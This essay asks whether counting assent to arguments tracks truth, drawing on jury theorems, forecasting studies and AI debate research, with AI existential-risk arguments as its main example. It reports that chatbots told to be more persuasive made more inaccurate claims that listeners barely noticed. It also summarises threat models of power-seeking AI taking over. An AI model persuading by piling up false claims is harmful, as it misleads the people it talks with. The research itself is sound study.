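# Does the popularity of arguments track their truth? Evidence from forecasting research and the case of AI risk

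## What is being counted, and what it means for a count to track truth

When informed people disagree about a forecast, a common shortcut is to count how many accept each argument. Survey researchers count experts, websites count upvotes, campaigners count signatures on open letters, and many readers take a high number as a reason to believe the conclusion. An argument is a set of premises offered in support of a conclusion, which in forecasting is usually a claim about a future event. Assent is a person's stated acceptance of an argument, by vote, rating, upvote or signature. A tally is a count or average of assent across people. How much a tally should change a forecast depends on what people assented to and whether their mistakes tend to cancel out or add up.

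*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is a convenient example, published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of some comparable loss of control over the future. The page sets out each argument step by step, lists counterarguments, and invites readers to vote. The premises of the "second species" argument, for instance, are that humans dominate other animals mainly because they think and coordinate better, that a species with superior abilities would come to dominate humans in the same way, and that AI will in effect be such a species. The conclusion is that AI will dominate humans. One counterargument is that human dominance may rest on storing and sharing information through culture. Another is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not dominated them.

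AI Impacts also posted *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. The poll question there was "do you find this argument compelling?"

### Four kinds of assent

A reader who votes yes may mean only that the argument is clear and that its conclusion would follow if its premises were true. Someone can think this of the second species argument and still believe that culture made humans dominant.

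Accepting the premises is a stronger commitment, since a person who accepts every premise of a valid argument has to accept its conclusion too. But people also accept conclusions without accepting a particular argument for them. One LessWrong commenter was concerned about AI but thought none of the ten arguments explained why very well. If this person voted against all ten, their votes would look the same as a sceptic's.

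Of the four, only giving the conclusion a probability yields a forecast. A yes or no answer is compatible with a wide range of probabilities. One voter on the AI Impacts page complained that the poll conflated "existential risk is possible" with "is likely". This voter answered the second question and often said no, but another reader with identical beliefs could have answered the first and said yes. The list's own argument from expert opinion reports that median members of several expert groups gave something like a 0.4% to 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. A reader who accepted all of that might settle on 3%, and so be 97% confident that the catastrophe will not happen.

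It also matters when people expect the disaster to happen. In *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a reply to the list, an AI researcher called the risk "absolutely real" but far enough off that work on AI capabilities should continue. It would be correct to count this researcher as accepting the conclusion, but we would learn little from that about the probability of disaster in the next ten years.

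One person's response can count in favor of an argument when measured by how compelling they rate it, and against it when measured by how their belief changes. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, AI Impacts asked members of the American public for the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Participants then read one argument, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling they found it from 1 to 5, and gave the probability again. One participant rated the argument 4 out of 5 but lowered the probability from 26% to 0%, the largest decrease possible from that starting point.

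The participant may have been persuaded by a counterargument, since some rounds of the survey included counterarguments under each argument, or may have answered carelessly. The participant's written comment appealed to what "most people" feel about AI, which is also a kind of count.

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in doing good effectively, let readers vote separately on a comment's overall merit and on whether they agree with it. *Overall karma vs agreement karma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that the two scores still move closely together, with some outliers, including a comment that drew strong agreement and a strong downvote. This may be partly because readers upvote what they agree with, but one commenter pointed out that widely read comments collect more votes of both kinds, which would produce the same pattern even if every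 voter kept the two judgments apart. An established user's vote can also count several times as much as a newcomer's, so neither score shows how many people approved or agreed.

### Scoring a tally against outcomes

A count of how many readers accept an argument's conclusion tracks truth if the more widely accepted conclusions turn out to be true more often. This is a pattern across many questions, so a single vote can't establish it. Suppose a researcher collects 200 arguments about events whose outcomes are now known, and divides them into the 100 whose conclusions more readers accepted and the 100 whose conclusions fewer accepted. If 70 of the more popular conclusions came true and only 40 of the less popular ones did, the count tracks truth on questions of that kind, and the popularity of a new argument of the same kind is some evidence for its conclusion. If 55 in each group came true,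 popularity is not evidence on those questions, however lopsided any particular vote was.

A tally can be useful even if the majority is usually wrong. If popular conclusions came true 20% of the time and unpopular ones 5% of the time, popularity would be evidence for a conclusion, even though most popular conclusions would still be false.

Any such check needs forecasting questions that have resolved, so their outcomes are known. Some subjects have many of them. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of forecasting by AI language models, drew 3,000 yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events.

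Researchers usually grade probability forecasts on resolved questions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The score for a set of questions is the average of the individual scores. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that scores run from 0 to 1 and that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

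The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the original score runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the modern score on a yes-or-no question. Ten rain forecasts in that paper scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart and said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts did better than this, so they contained information about when it would rain.

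Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report a probability other than the one they believed, and the Brier score does this. Someone who believes that rain is 70% likely can expect to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty, where lower is better. A rating of 4 out of 5 can't be scored this way, because no event makes it right or wrong. A researcher can check whether ratings correlate with outcomes across many resolved questions, but the raters never find out that they erred.

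### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic mathematical case for trusting a count is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement. A group chooses by majority vote between two alternatives, one of which is correct. The theorem has two conditions:

- Competence: every voter has the same probability of being right, and that probability is above one half.
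- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on the probability that any other voter is right.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. The votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands on the correct answer more than half the time. Over many tosses, the share of correct results settles near that probability, so the majority ends up correct.

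With 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The group must be much larger if its voters are less accurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, for the majority to be right more than 80% of the time, it takes 17 voters if each is right 60% of the time, 71 voters at 55%, and 1,771 voters at 51%.

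If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. When each of the 101 voters is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, far less often than a single voter.

Someone who sees only the tally cannot tell these cases apart. A typical vote is 61 to 40 for the right answer at 60% accuracy and about 56 to 45 for the wrong answer at 45%, so both look like a modest majority. The theorem also applies only to votes that are themselves correct or incorrect. It therefore covers votes on whether to accept a conclusion or a factual premise, but not polls on whether an argument is compelling.

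A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but that isn't enough to make their votes independent. Voters can still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence, concepts or methods. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on the security camera footage. Most jurors will convict him even if they have never spoken to each other.

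An example shows how this changes the theorem's result. Suppose that on three questions in four, the shared evidence points the right way and each person is right 70% of the time. On the fourth, it misleads them and each person is right 30% of the time. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall, as before. But a majority of 101 people will almost always be right on the first three questions and almost always wrong on the fourth, so it is right 75% of the time instead of 98%. Adding a million voters would not raise that figure. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) prove a more general version for the median of a group's judgments. When circumstances sometimes mislead everyone, larger groups can still be more accurate than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off short of certainty.

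In practice, people rarely require strict independence. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives the working version of the two conditions: individuals must be more accurate than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Much the same holds when people give numbers instead of votes. Dietrich and List retell the best-known success. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported about 800 people's guesses of the weight of an ox at an English agricultural fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, an error of 0.75%. Individual guesses were much further off on average, but the high and low ones balanced out.

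Errors balance out only if they scatter around the truth. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a mathematical model of panels and committees, splits a judge's error into a part that all the judges share and parts specific to one judge or one occasion. Averaging shrinks only the unshared parts.

Suppose five engineers estimate how many months a factory will take to build, and the true answer is 40. If their personal errors are −6, −2, 0, +3 and +5 months, they guess 34, 38, 40, 43 and 45, and the average is exactly 40. Suppose all five have also read the same optimistic planning document, which lowers every estimate by 10 months. They then guess 24, 28, 30, 33 and 35, and the average is 30. Averaging still cancels the personal errors, but it doesn't reduce the shared error.

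With 500 such engineers, a typical personal error of 4 months would shrink to about a fifth of a month in the average, so the group would converge very precisely on 30. The problem could not be detected from the spread of the guesses, which is 11 months from lowest to highest with or without the planning document. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), a paper on combining forecasts, also makes the point that when judges draw on common information, the resulting bias does not shrink as the crowd grows.

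The misled engineers still count as a wise crowd by one definition. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) calls a crowd wise if its combined judgment has a smaller expected squared error than the judgment of a member picked at random. The engineers' average of 30 has a squared error of 100, while their five individual guesses have a mean squared error of about 115. The group beats its typical member but is still ten months out. Evidence that "the crowd outperforms individuals" is common in this field, but it does not by itself show that the crowd is close to the truth.

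### What makes a technical forecast contested

Galton could check the crowd's guesses against the ox's actual weight. A contested forecast is one on which informed people disagree and for which no such check is available in time to be useful.

Part of the trouble is a lack of past cases. Brier's forecaster could fall back on how often it rains, but there is no such frequency for more capable machines taking control from the species that built them. People therefore reason from analogies to other species, corporations and earlier dangerous technologies, and they disagree about which analogy is closest.

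Questions about AI risk also resolve late or never. In a counterargument to its own entry on expert opinion, AI Impacts says that most of the expert groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and that none, to its knowledge, has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. Human extinction is an extreme case, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened.

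Experts also disagree about what counts as evidence. In the LessWrong discussion of the list, one commenter rejected the opinion of AI experts, saying that they had mostly dismissed the prospect of human-level AI and that their predicted dates shifted by 20 years when the wording of the question changed slightly. Another replied that the experts had called AI risky when they could have declined to, and that this was important evidence, especially from people outside the forum's circle. More survey data would not obviously resolve this disagreement, because the two commenters dispute how much such data is worth.

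The competence condition is therefore very hard to check where it matters most. Finding out whether a group is right 60% or 45% of the time takes resolved questions, and a contested forecast has few or none of its own. The estimate has to come from resolved questions on shorter horizons or in neighbouring fields, and people can disagree about how much those questions resemble the contested one.

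## How often people prefer the argument that supports the right answer

The most direct way to estimate competence is to give people arguments about questions with known answers and measure how often they prefer the argument for the more accurate answer. This proportion is called the hit rate. Someone who chose by tossing a coin would average 50%.

### Choosing between two arguments

In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) measured how often people prefer the argument for the right answer on a wide range of problems. Teams of 5 to 21 volunteers had 48 hours to solve logic puzzles, questions from business-school admission tests, probability problems and tasks such as working out where someone took a photo. Each team submitted an answer with a rationale, its written reasons for the answer. The 279 rationales averaged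 162 words. Then 218 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, read the problems and compared the rationales two at a time. They chose the one they thought justified its answer better, without knowing how accurate either answer was.

These novices had a hit rate of 62.2%. Six experts, who had postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning and had taught logic, had a hit rate of 74.4%. Both figures exclude pairs with equally accurate answers. The experts judged only nine of the 17 problems, mostly in logic and analysis. On the rationales both groups judged, the novices scored 66% and the experts 76%, so the difference in skill is probably closer to ten points than twelve.

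*Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022), an earlier conference version, reported higher figures for the same experiments, 68% for novices and 78% for experts. It scored the majority choice of raters on each pair, then took a plain average over the problems. The journal version scored every individual choice and probably pooled them all, since its totals are lower than the plain averages of its own results for each problem, which come to 65% and 81%. Pooling gives more weight to problems with few ties, including several on which raters did badly. The journal figures are the better guide to how often a single reader is right.

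The two versions also allow a rough check of the jury theorem. Averaged over problems, single novices were right 65% of the time and majorities of three 68%. Three independent voters who are each right 65% of the time would produce a correct majority 72% of the time. Problems that mislead most readers would produce a shortfall like this.

### Problems that mislead readers

The results for individual problems vary enormously. The table shows 11 of the 17.

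| Problem | Correct team answers | Novice hit rate | Expert hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual pattern puzzle | 94% | 98% | 93% |
| Critique of an argument, first problem | 78% | 87% | 96% |
| Syllogisms | 90% | 77% | 92% |
| Drawing conclusions from data | 74% | 74% | 86% |
| Finding the source of a document | 17% | 74% | not tested |
| Identifying an object | 75% | 65% | 90% |
| Logical reasoning | 61% | 60% | 72% |
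| Locating a photo, first problem | 62% | 60% | 65% |
| Simple Bayesian problem | 7% | 52% | 44% |
| Number of candies in a jar | 23% | 51% | not tested |
| Critique of an argument, second problem | 86% | 36% | not tested |

Even a good reader can go wrong on the Bayesian problem, which asks people to update a probability given new evidence. There are two groups of 100 people. In group A, 20% have a flying license, and in group B, 60% do. A person picked at random from the 200 has no license. How likely is this person to be in group A? There are 80 people without a license in group A and 40 in group B, so the answer is 80/120, or about 67%.

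Marcoci and colleagues print two of the teams' rationales for this problem. In one, the team does the calculation above in a few lines. In the other, which is longer, the team cites Bayes' theorem, fills in each term and gets 25%, which would be right if the person *did* have a license. A reader who checks whether the argument looks like competent probability theory will probably prefer the second. The reader more or less has to solve the problem to see that it is wrong.

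Only 7% of the answers to this problem were correct, so most choices were between two wrong answers, one of them closer to the truth. But when teams had to find the source of a document, novices had a hit rate of 74% even though only 17% of the answers were correct, perhaps because a source is hard to find but easy to recognize once someone has found it. The conference paper makes this point about the photos. Recognizing São Paulo takes familiarity with its phone booths and streetlights, but anyone who recognizes it can convince the rest of the team with a link to Google Street View.

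The last row of the table is the most worrying for anyone who judges arguments by their popularity. Teams got this problem right 86% of the time, but novices preferred the rationale for the better answer only 36% of the time. There were only 13 rationales, so about two were wrong, and a single well-written one of these could explain much of the result. Still, it means that readers can be bad at choosing between arguments about a question that groups usually answer correctly.

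### Rated arguments in a forecasting tournament

For most of these problems, a reader could in principle have checked the answer on the spot. Forecasts are different, because the answer doesn't exist yet. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, examined what happens in that case. (Two of them, Christopher Karvetski and Philip Tetlock, also worked on the journal version of the previous study.)

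The main data come from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for geopolitical events and often wrote a rationale. In the last season, the organizers showed some of these rationales as tips to forecasters on a parallel platform, who rated their usefulness from 1 to 5. The rating scale followed a checklist of good forecasting practice from the tournament's training. The raters had already forecast the same questions, and they saw each rationale without its probability.

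Among 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each, the correlation between the average rating and the accuracy of the forecast was .07. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each forecast's Brier score with that of the median of other recent forecasts on the same question.

Converting the correlation to a percentage allows a rough comparison with the earlier results. If ratings and accuracy both followed bell curves, then with a correlation of .07, the better-rated of two rationales would come with the more accurate forecast about 52% of the time. Brier scores don't follow a bell curve, so this figure is approximate, but it is much closer to 50%, the rate expected by chance, than to 62%.

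The raters preferred longer arguments. Their ratings had a correlation of .62 with the square root of the word count, although length had almost no relationship with accuracy. They also tended to give higher marks to factual, concrete reasoning and lower marks to gut feelings and one-sided evidence, and these features were related to accuracy in the way the raters assumed. But they gave length and facts too much weight and almost ignored extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of a bad forecast once the researchers controlled for the other features.

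Length was a better guide to accuracy in the earlier experiment than in the tournament, where preferring longer arguments would have been useless. On the nine problems that both groups judged, word count had a correlation of .27 with accuracy, not far below the .34 for how often novices chose a rationale. A reader who preferred longer arguments would therefore have looked fairly competent on those problems.

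The tournament raters also often disagreed with each other. Their average Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was .24. When the researchers reduced the scale to high and low ratings, pairs of raters agreed 68.6% of the time, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance, and kappa fell to .12. When choosing between two rationales, novices agreed 70.6% of the time and experts 81%. Chance agreement there is 50%, so the equivalent kappas are about .41 and .62.

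Forecasts became more accurate as the ratings of their rationales rose, but only among the worst-rated third of rationales. A reader could reasonably treat a very poor rating as a warning, but would gain nothing by preferring an excellent rating to a good one.

Ratings tracked accuracy better in a second dataset, from Team Dynamics, an experiment on team discussion. The dataset covers 42,809 rationales for forecasts of numerical quantities, all written before the discussion began. Readers rated how much a rationale helped them to update their own forecast. These ratings had a correlation of .19 with accuracy, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 56%. Length was the strongest single predictor of the ratings, at .53. The result may be better because a numerical outcome gives more information about the quality of a forecast than a yes or no does. The different instructions to raters may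 also have helped, and the data can't separate the two effects.

### How high the correlation could have been

A correlation of .07 is small, but no indicator predicts the accuracy of single forecasts very well, because luck plays such a large part. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 50%. The first forecast is better, but three times in ten the event will happen and the first forecaster will get the worse Brier score (0.49, against 0.25 for the second).

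Karvetski and colleagues tested other indicators of accuracy by using data from one season of the tournament to predict accuracy in the next. A forecaster's past accuracy had an average correlation of .13 with the accuracy of their individual forecasts. The best indicator, with a correlation of .16, was a score from an AI language model that checked each rationale for 60 patterns of good and bad reasoning, which the researchers had weighted using earlier results. By comparison, the .07 for people's ratings is weak but not absurdly low. However, the same kind of AI score reached .23 on the rationales that people had rated, so the text contained useful information that the raters missed.

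Averaging over many forecasts removes much of the luck. Among 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales, the correlation between a person's average rating and their overall accuracy was .40. In the second dataset, with 2,221 forecasters, it was .33. At these correlations, the higher-rated of two forecasters is the more accurate one about 63% and 61% of the time, respectively. Given enough rated rationales, a forecaster's average rating is therefore a moderately good guide to their accuracy, but past accuracy is a better one. Its correlation with accuracy in the next season was .70, which corresponds to picking the better forecaster about 75% of the time.

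A tally on one argument about one event resembles the single forecast, where the correlation is low. It is low partly because the outcome itself is uncertain, so it understates how well readers recognize a sensible probability. But someone with a single tally can't average over ten rationales by the same author.

The researchers also tried to improve group forecasts by taking the first 30 forecasts on each question, keeping the top 20 or top 10 by some indicator, and comparing the mean or median of those with that of all 30. Selecting people with a good past record, or people whose rationales had scored well on average across the season, gave some of the clearest gains. Selecting individual forecasts by the score of their own rationale did little, especially when the group forecast was a median. A low score identifies bad forecasts, but a median already limits the influence of outliers. None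 of the rationale scores in this test came from human readers. On individual tournament forecasts, human ratings were less accurate than the AI model's scores, so there is little reason to expect them to work better as a filter.

### Persuasive messages and accurate ones

People can also show agreement by changing their opinions, and how much is said matters a lot there too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI chatbots argue about 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in the UK. They checked more than 466,000 of the chatbots' factual claims using an AI model with web search, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

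Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than simply telling the chatbot to be as persuasive as it could. When told to use facts and evidence, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

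The false claims don't seem to explain why the chatbots were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims were somewhat less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. One form of training made claims about five percentage points more accurate without any clear effect on persuasion. The most likely explanation is that chatbots persuade by making many claims, and that they make more mistakes when pushed to make more claims.

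A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested chatbots and people, including professional fundraisers and world-champion debaters. The number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between 13 groups of conversations, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it.

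Listeners could barely tell when they were hearing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of .05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

None of these figures measures how often people prefer the argument that supports the right answer, because there is no known right answer to whether the UK should adopt a policy, and people can defend a sound policy with false claims. The experiments do show that adding claims to an argument can make it more persuasive, and that readers don't reliably discount the false ones. If the same holds for arguments about AI risk, a long and detailed argument will get more votes than a short one of equal merit.

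Much of this agreement is also temporary, so a poll taken right after people read an argument will overstate its lasting effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9.

### Hearing both sides

Nobody argued for the other side in those conversations, but AI safety researchers have run experiments in which two advocates defend opposite answers to a question and a judge decides between them. They study this because people may have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and judging a debate between two such systems may be easier than checking their work. The share of judges who pick the right answer is another hit rate.

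*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest such experiment. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One copy of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Judges chose between the statements before reading the debate and again afterward.

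The share of human judges who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read the debate. When a single AI argued for one of the two statements instead, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The best result, 65.3%, came from a weighted vote among several judges who had read the debate.

The gain from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but the final score isn't clearly better than guessing. The 507 participants took part in five experiments, about 100 people in each, and if 100 people guessed by tossing coins, their score would typically be about five points away from 50%. The debate mostly undid the judges' initial mistakes. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

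The result for a single advocate is poor partly because the advocate defended the false statement half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right exactly half the time. Earlier experiments had the same design. According to a review in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in those experiments were less accurate with one advocate than with two, and many of the human judges' errors arose because the advocate obscured the relevant evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this handicap by using a different comparison. But the handicap is realistic for some purposes, because someone who reads only the case for a conclusion usually doesn't know whether the author is right.

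Carro and colleagues summarize other debate experiments, which have had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help judges answer questions about a text they couldn't read in full. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and found that judges did better with two debaters than with one. Khan and colleagues (2024) used a similar setup and found that judges became *more* accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, the opposite of the pattern in the chatbot conversations. Persuasive skill seems less dangerous when an equally skilled opponent can point out what the other side omitted.

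The benefit of debate shrinks when the debaters have no special access to the answer. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that in that case debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge the question directly. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites work by Engels and colleagues (2025) in which debate was the most successful of several methods for supervising a stronger AI system, but every method worked less often as that system became stronger.

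### When readers' preferences are informative

Readers do best when they can check the answer, or at least the decisive step, themselves. In the pattern puzzle, for example, a correct explanation lets the reader see that the missing piece fits. The Bayesian problem had an equally definite answer, but readers had to redo the calculation to check it, and hit rates were close to chance or below it.

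Having all the relevant information also matters. Marcoci and colleagues expected better arguments to go with better answers "at least when we have all the relevant evidence", and most of their problems included everything needed to solve them. In the debates that helped judges most, the hidden text contained the answer and both sides could quote from it. People debating a forecast can correct each other's claims about the present, but they have no text that contains the answer.

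Skill helps a lot when the other conditions hold. Experts beat novices by 25 points at identifying an object and by 15 points on syllogisms, though they did eight points worse on the Bayesian problem. But skill at judging arguments doesn't seem to make up for having an answer that nobody can check. The tournament raters had relevant experience and a checklist designed for the task, yet their ratings were only slightly better than chance at picking out the more accurate forecast.

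A hit rate measured on one kind of problem also may not hold for another. Marcoci and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict accuracy from the wording of rationales. It did well on new rationales for the same problems but worse than a simple word count on new problems.

For a contested technical forecast, the 52% to 56% from forecasting rationales is the closest match, and the 62% and 74% from problems with known answers are too high. Even the lower range may be too high for readers of arguments about AI risk, because the tournament questions resolved within months and came from a field with plenty of precedents, and the raters had their own forecasts at stake.

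## Choosing what to count: arguments, premises, conclusions or probabilities

The hit rates of 52% to 56% come from people rating whole rationales. Researchers could instead ask people about each premise, about the conclusion alone, or for a probability. The same people can seem to accept a conclusion under one of these questions and reject it under another, even if they all answer honestly and reason correctly.

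### A majority for each premise and against the conclusion

Dietrich and List give an example with three experts and two premises about the year 2050. One premise is that greenhouse gases will exceed a certain concentration. The other is that if they do, the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free.

| | Gases will exceed the level | If they do, the ocean will be ice-free | The ocean will be ice-free |
|---|---|---|---|
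| Expert 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Expert 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert's views are consistent, but the majority views are not, because most experts accept each premise of a valid argument and most reject its conclusion. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A campaigner could truthfully report that two-thirds of the experts accept each premise, and an opponent that two-thirds reject the conclusion.

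Numerical estimates have the same problem. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. The median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. The average estimate of GDP also differs from the product of the other two averages.

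Dietrich and List prove that when three or more questions constrain each other, no method can settle each question using only the answers to that question and also meet five other conditions, including treating everyone equally and always giving consistent results. One solution is to let some answers override others, for instance by taking the group's view of the premises and deducing the conclusion from it.

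### Which vote finds the truth more often

Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, ask whether a group should vote on the premises or on the conclusion. They imagine a dean who should grant tenure only to candidates who are good enough at both teaching and research. The dean can hold a separate vote on each and grant tenure if the candidate passes both, or hold a single vote on tenure. They assume, as in Condorcet's theorem, that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right about each premise, and that all these judgments are independent.

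Voting on premises is always better if the group has to be right for the right reasons, which here means being right about both teaching and research. If only the verdict matters, voting on premises is still usually better, but voting on the conclusion can be more accurate when there are few voters, they aren't very competent, and few candidates meet both standards. This is because mistakes can cancel out. If a candidate is a good researcher and a bad teacher, a voter who believes the reverse will still correctly vote no.

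This advantage can be worth very little. Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time and each premise is true half the time. In Bovens and Rabinowicz's model, three voters reach the right verdict 71% of the time by voting on premises and 73% by voting on the conclusion. But the conclusion is false 75% of the time, so rejecting every candidate would beat both methods.

With 101 such voters, voting on the premises gives the right verdict 98% of the time and voting on the conclusion 75%, which is again what you'd get by always saying no. When the conclusion is true, a voter accepts it only if they are right about both premises, which happens 36% of the time, so the majority almost never accepts it. For a large group to accept a true conclusion, its members have to be right about each premise more than 71% of the time if there are two premises, and more than 87% if there are five. If real voters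 resemble these, a majority's rejection of a long argument's conclusion is weak evidence that the conclusion is false.

All this assumes that people judge each premise better than chance and that they vote sincerely. When the vote is on premises, someone who rejects the conclusion can vote strategically against a premise they accept.

The result also depends on how someone divides up the argument. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that a group can reject A and reject B by majority vote but still accept "A or B". Suppose one person thinks AI could take over by hacking, another thinks it could do so with an engineered virus, and a third thinks neither would work. Two of the three reject each route, even though two of them believe that some route would work. A survey about specific scenarios would make this group look more sceptical than it is.

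### How much assent survives several steps

Suppose that 80% of people accept each of five premises. If their answers to the five are independent, only about 33% accept all of them (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But with the same five tallies, the share could be anything from 0% (if a different fifth of the group rejects each premise) to 80% (if the same people reject every premise). To find the actual share, a survey has to record each person's full set of answers.

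The arithmetic also applies to a single person's probabilities. Someone who thinks five independent premises are each 80% likely would probably vote yes on all of them, but should give only a 33% chance that all five are true.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke one argument for AI risk into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The product of these probabilities was about 5%. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, then collected reviews from outside researchers, nine of whom gave a probability for every premise.

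The company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, people chosen for their top records in forecasting tournaments. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The table compares the three sets of estimates.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's report | Superforecaster median | Range among nine reviewers | Reviewers at 50% or more |
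|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the uses of power | 65% | 80% | 25% to 90% | 7 |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 20% to 90% | 8 |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | 0.1% to 80% | 6 |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 10% to 90% | 6 |
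| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 0.5% to 95% | 6 |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 50% to 98% | 9 |
| All six | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% to 65% | 1 |

The last column shows a real case in which majorities accepted every premise but a majority rejected the conclusion. At least six of the nine reviewers put each premise at 50% or more, but only one put the conclusion that high. Three others gave every premise at least 50% but gave the conclusion 9%, 12% and 30%. In a yes-or-no poll on the premises, these three could have looked like firm believers in the argument.

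The overall estimates from all twelve reviewers, including those who skipped or changed some premises, ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. With estimates this far apart, the median of about 3% is a poor summary of the group's views.

Asking about premises shows where people disagree. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three, so their lower overall figure, 1% against 5%, doesn't reflect greater scepticism about every premise. The sixth premise, that losing power to AI would be a catastrophe, is partly an ethical claim, as Carlsmith notes, and no event will settle it.

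### Does multiplying understate the risk?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought Carlsmith's figure was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares took a three-premise version of the argument, assigned the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and multiplied them to get 77%. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about AI itself. But Soares also argued that splitting a claim into many steps pushes people toward low probabilities, a mistake known as the multi-stage fallacy.

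People may estimate the probability of a later premise without imagining that the earlier ones have come true, which can make their combined estimate too low. Suppose two premises are each 50% likely, but the second is 90% likely if the first is true. The chance of both is 45%, but someone who forgets the connection will say 25%. Multiplying is still correct when premises are correlated, as long as each probability takes the earlier premises as given.

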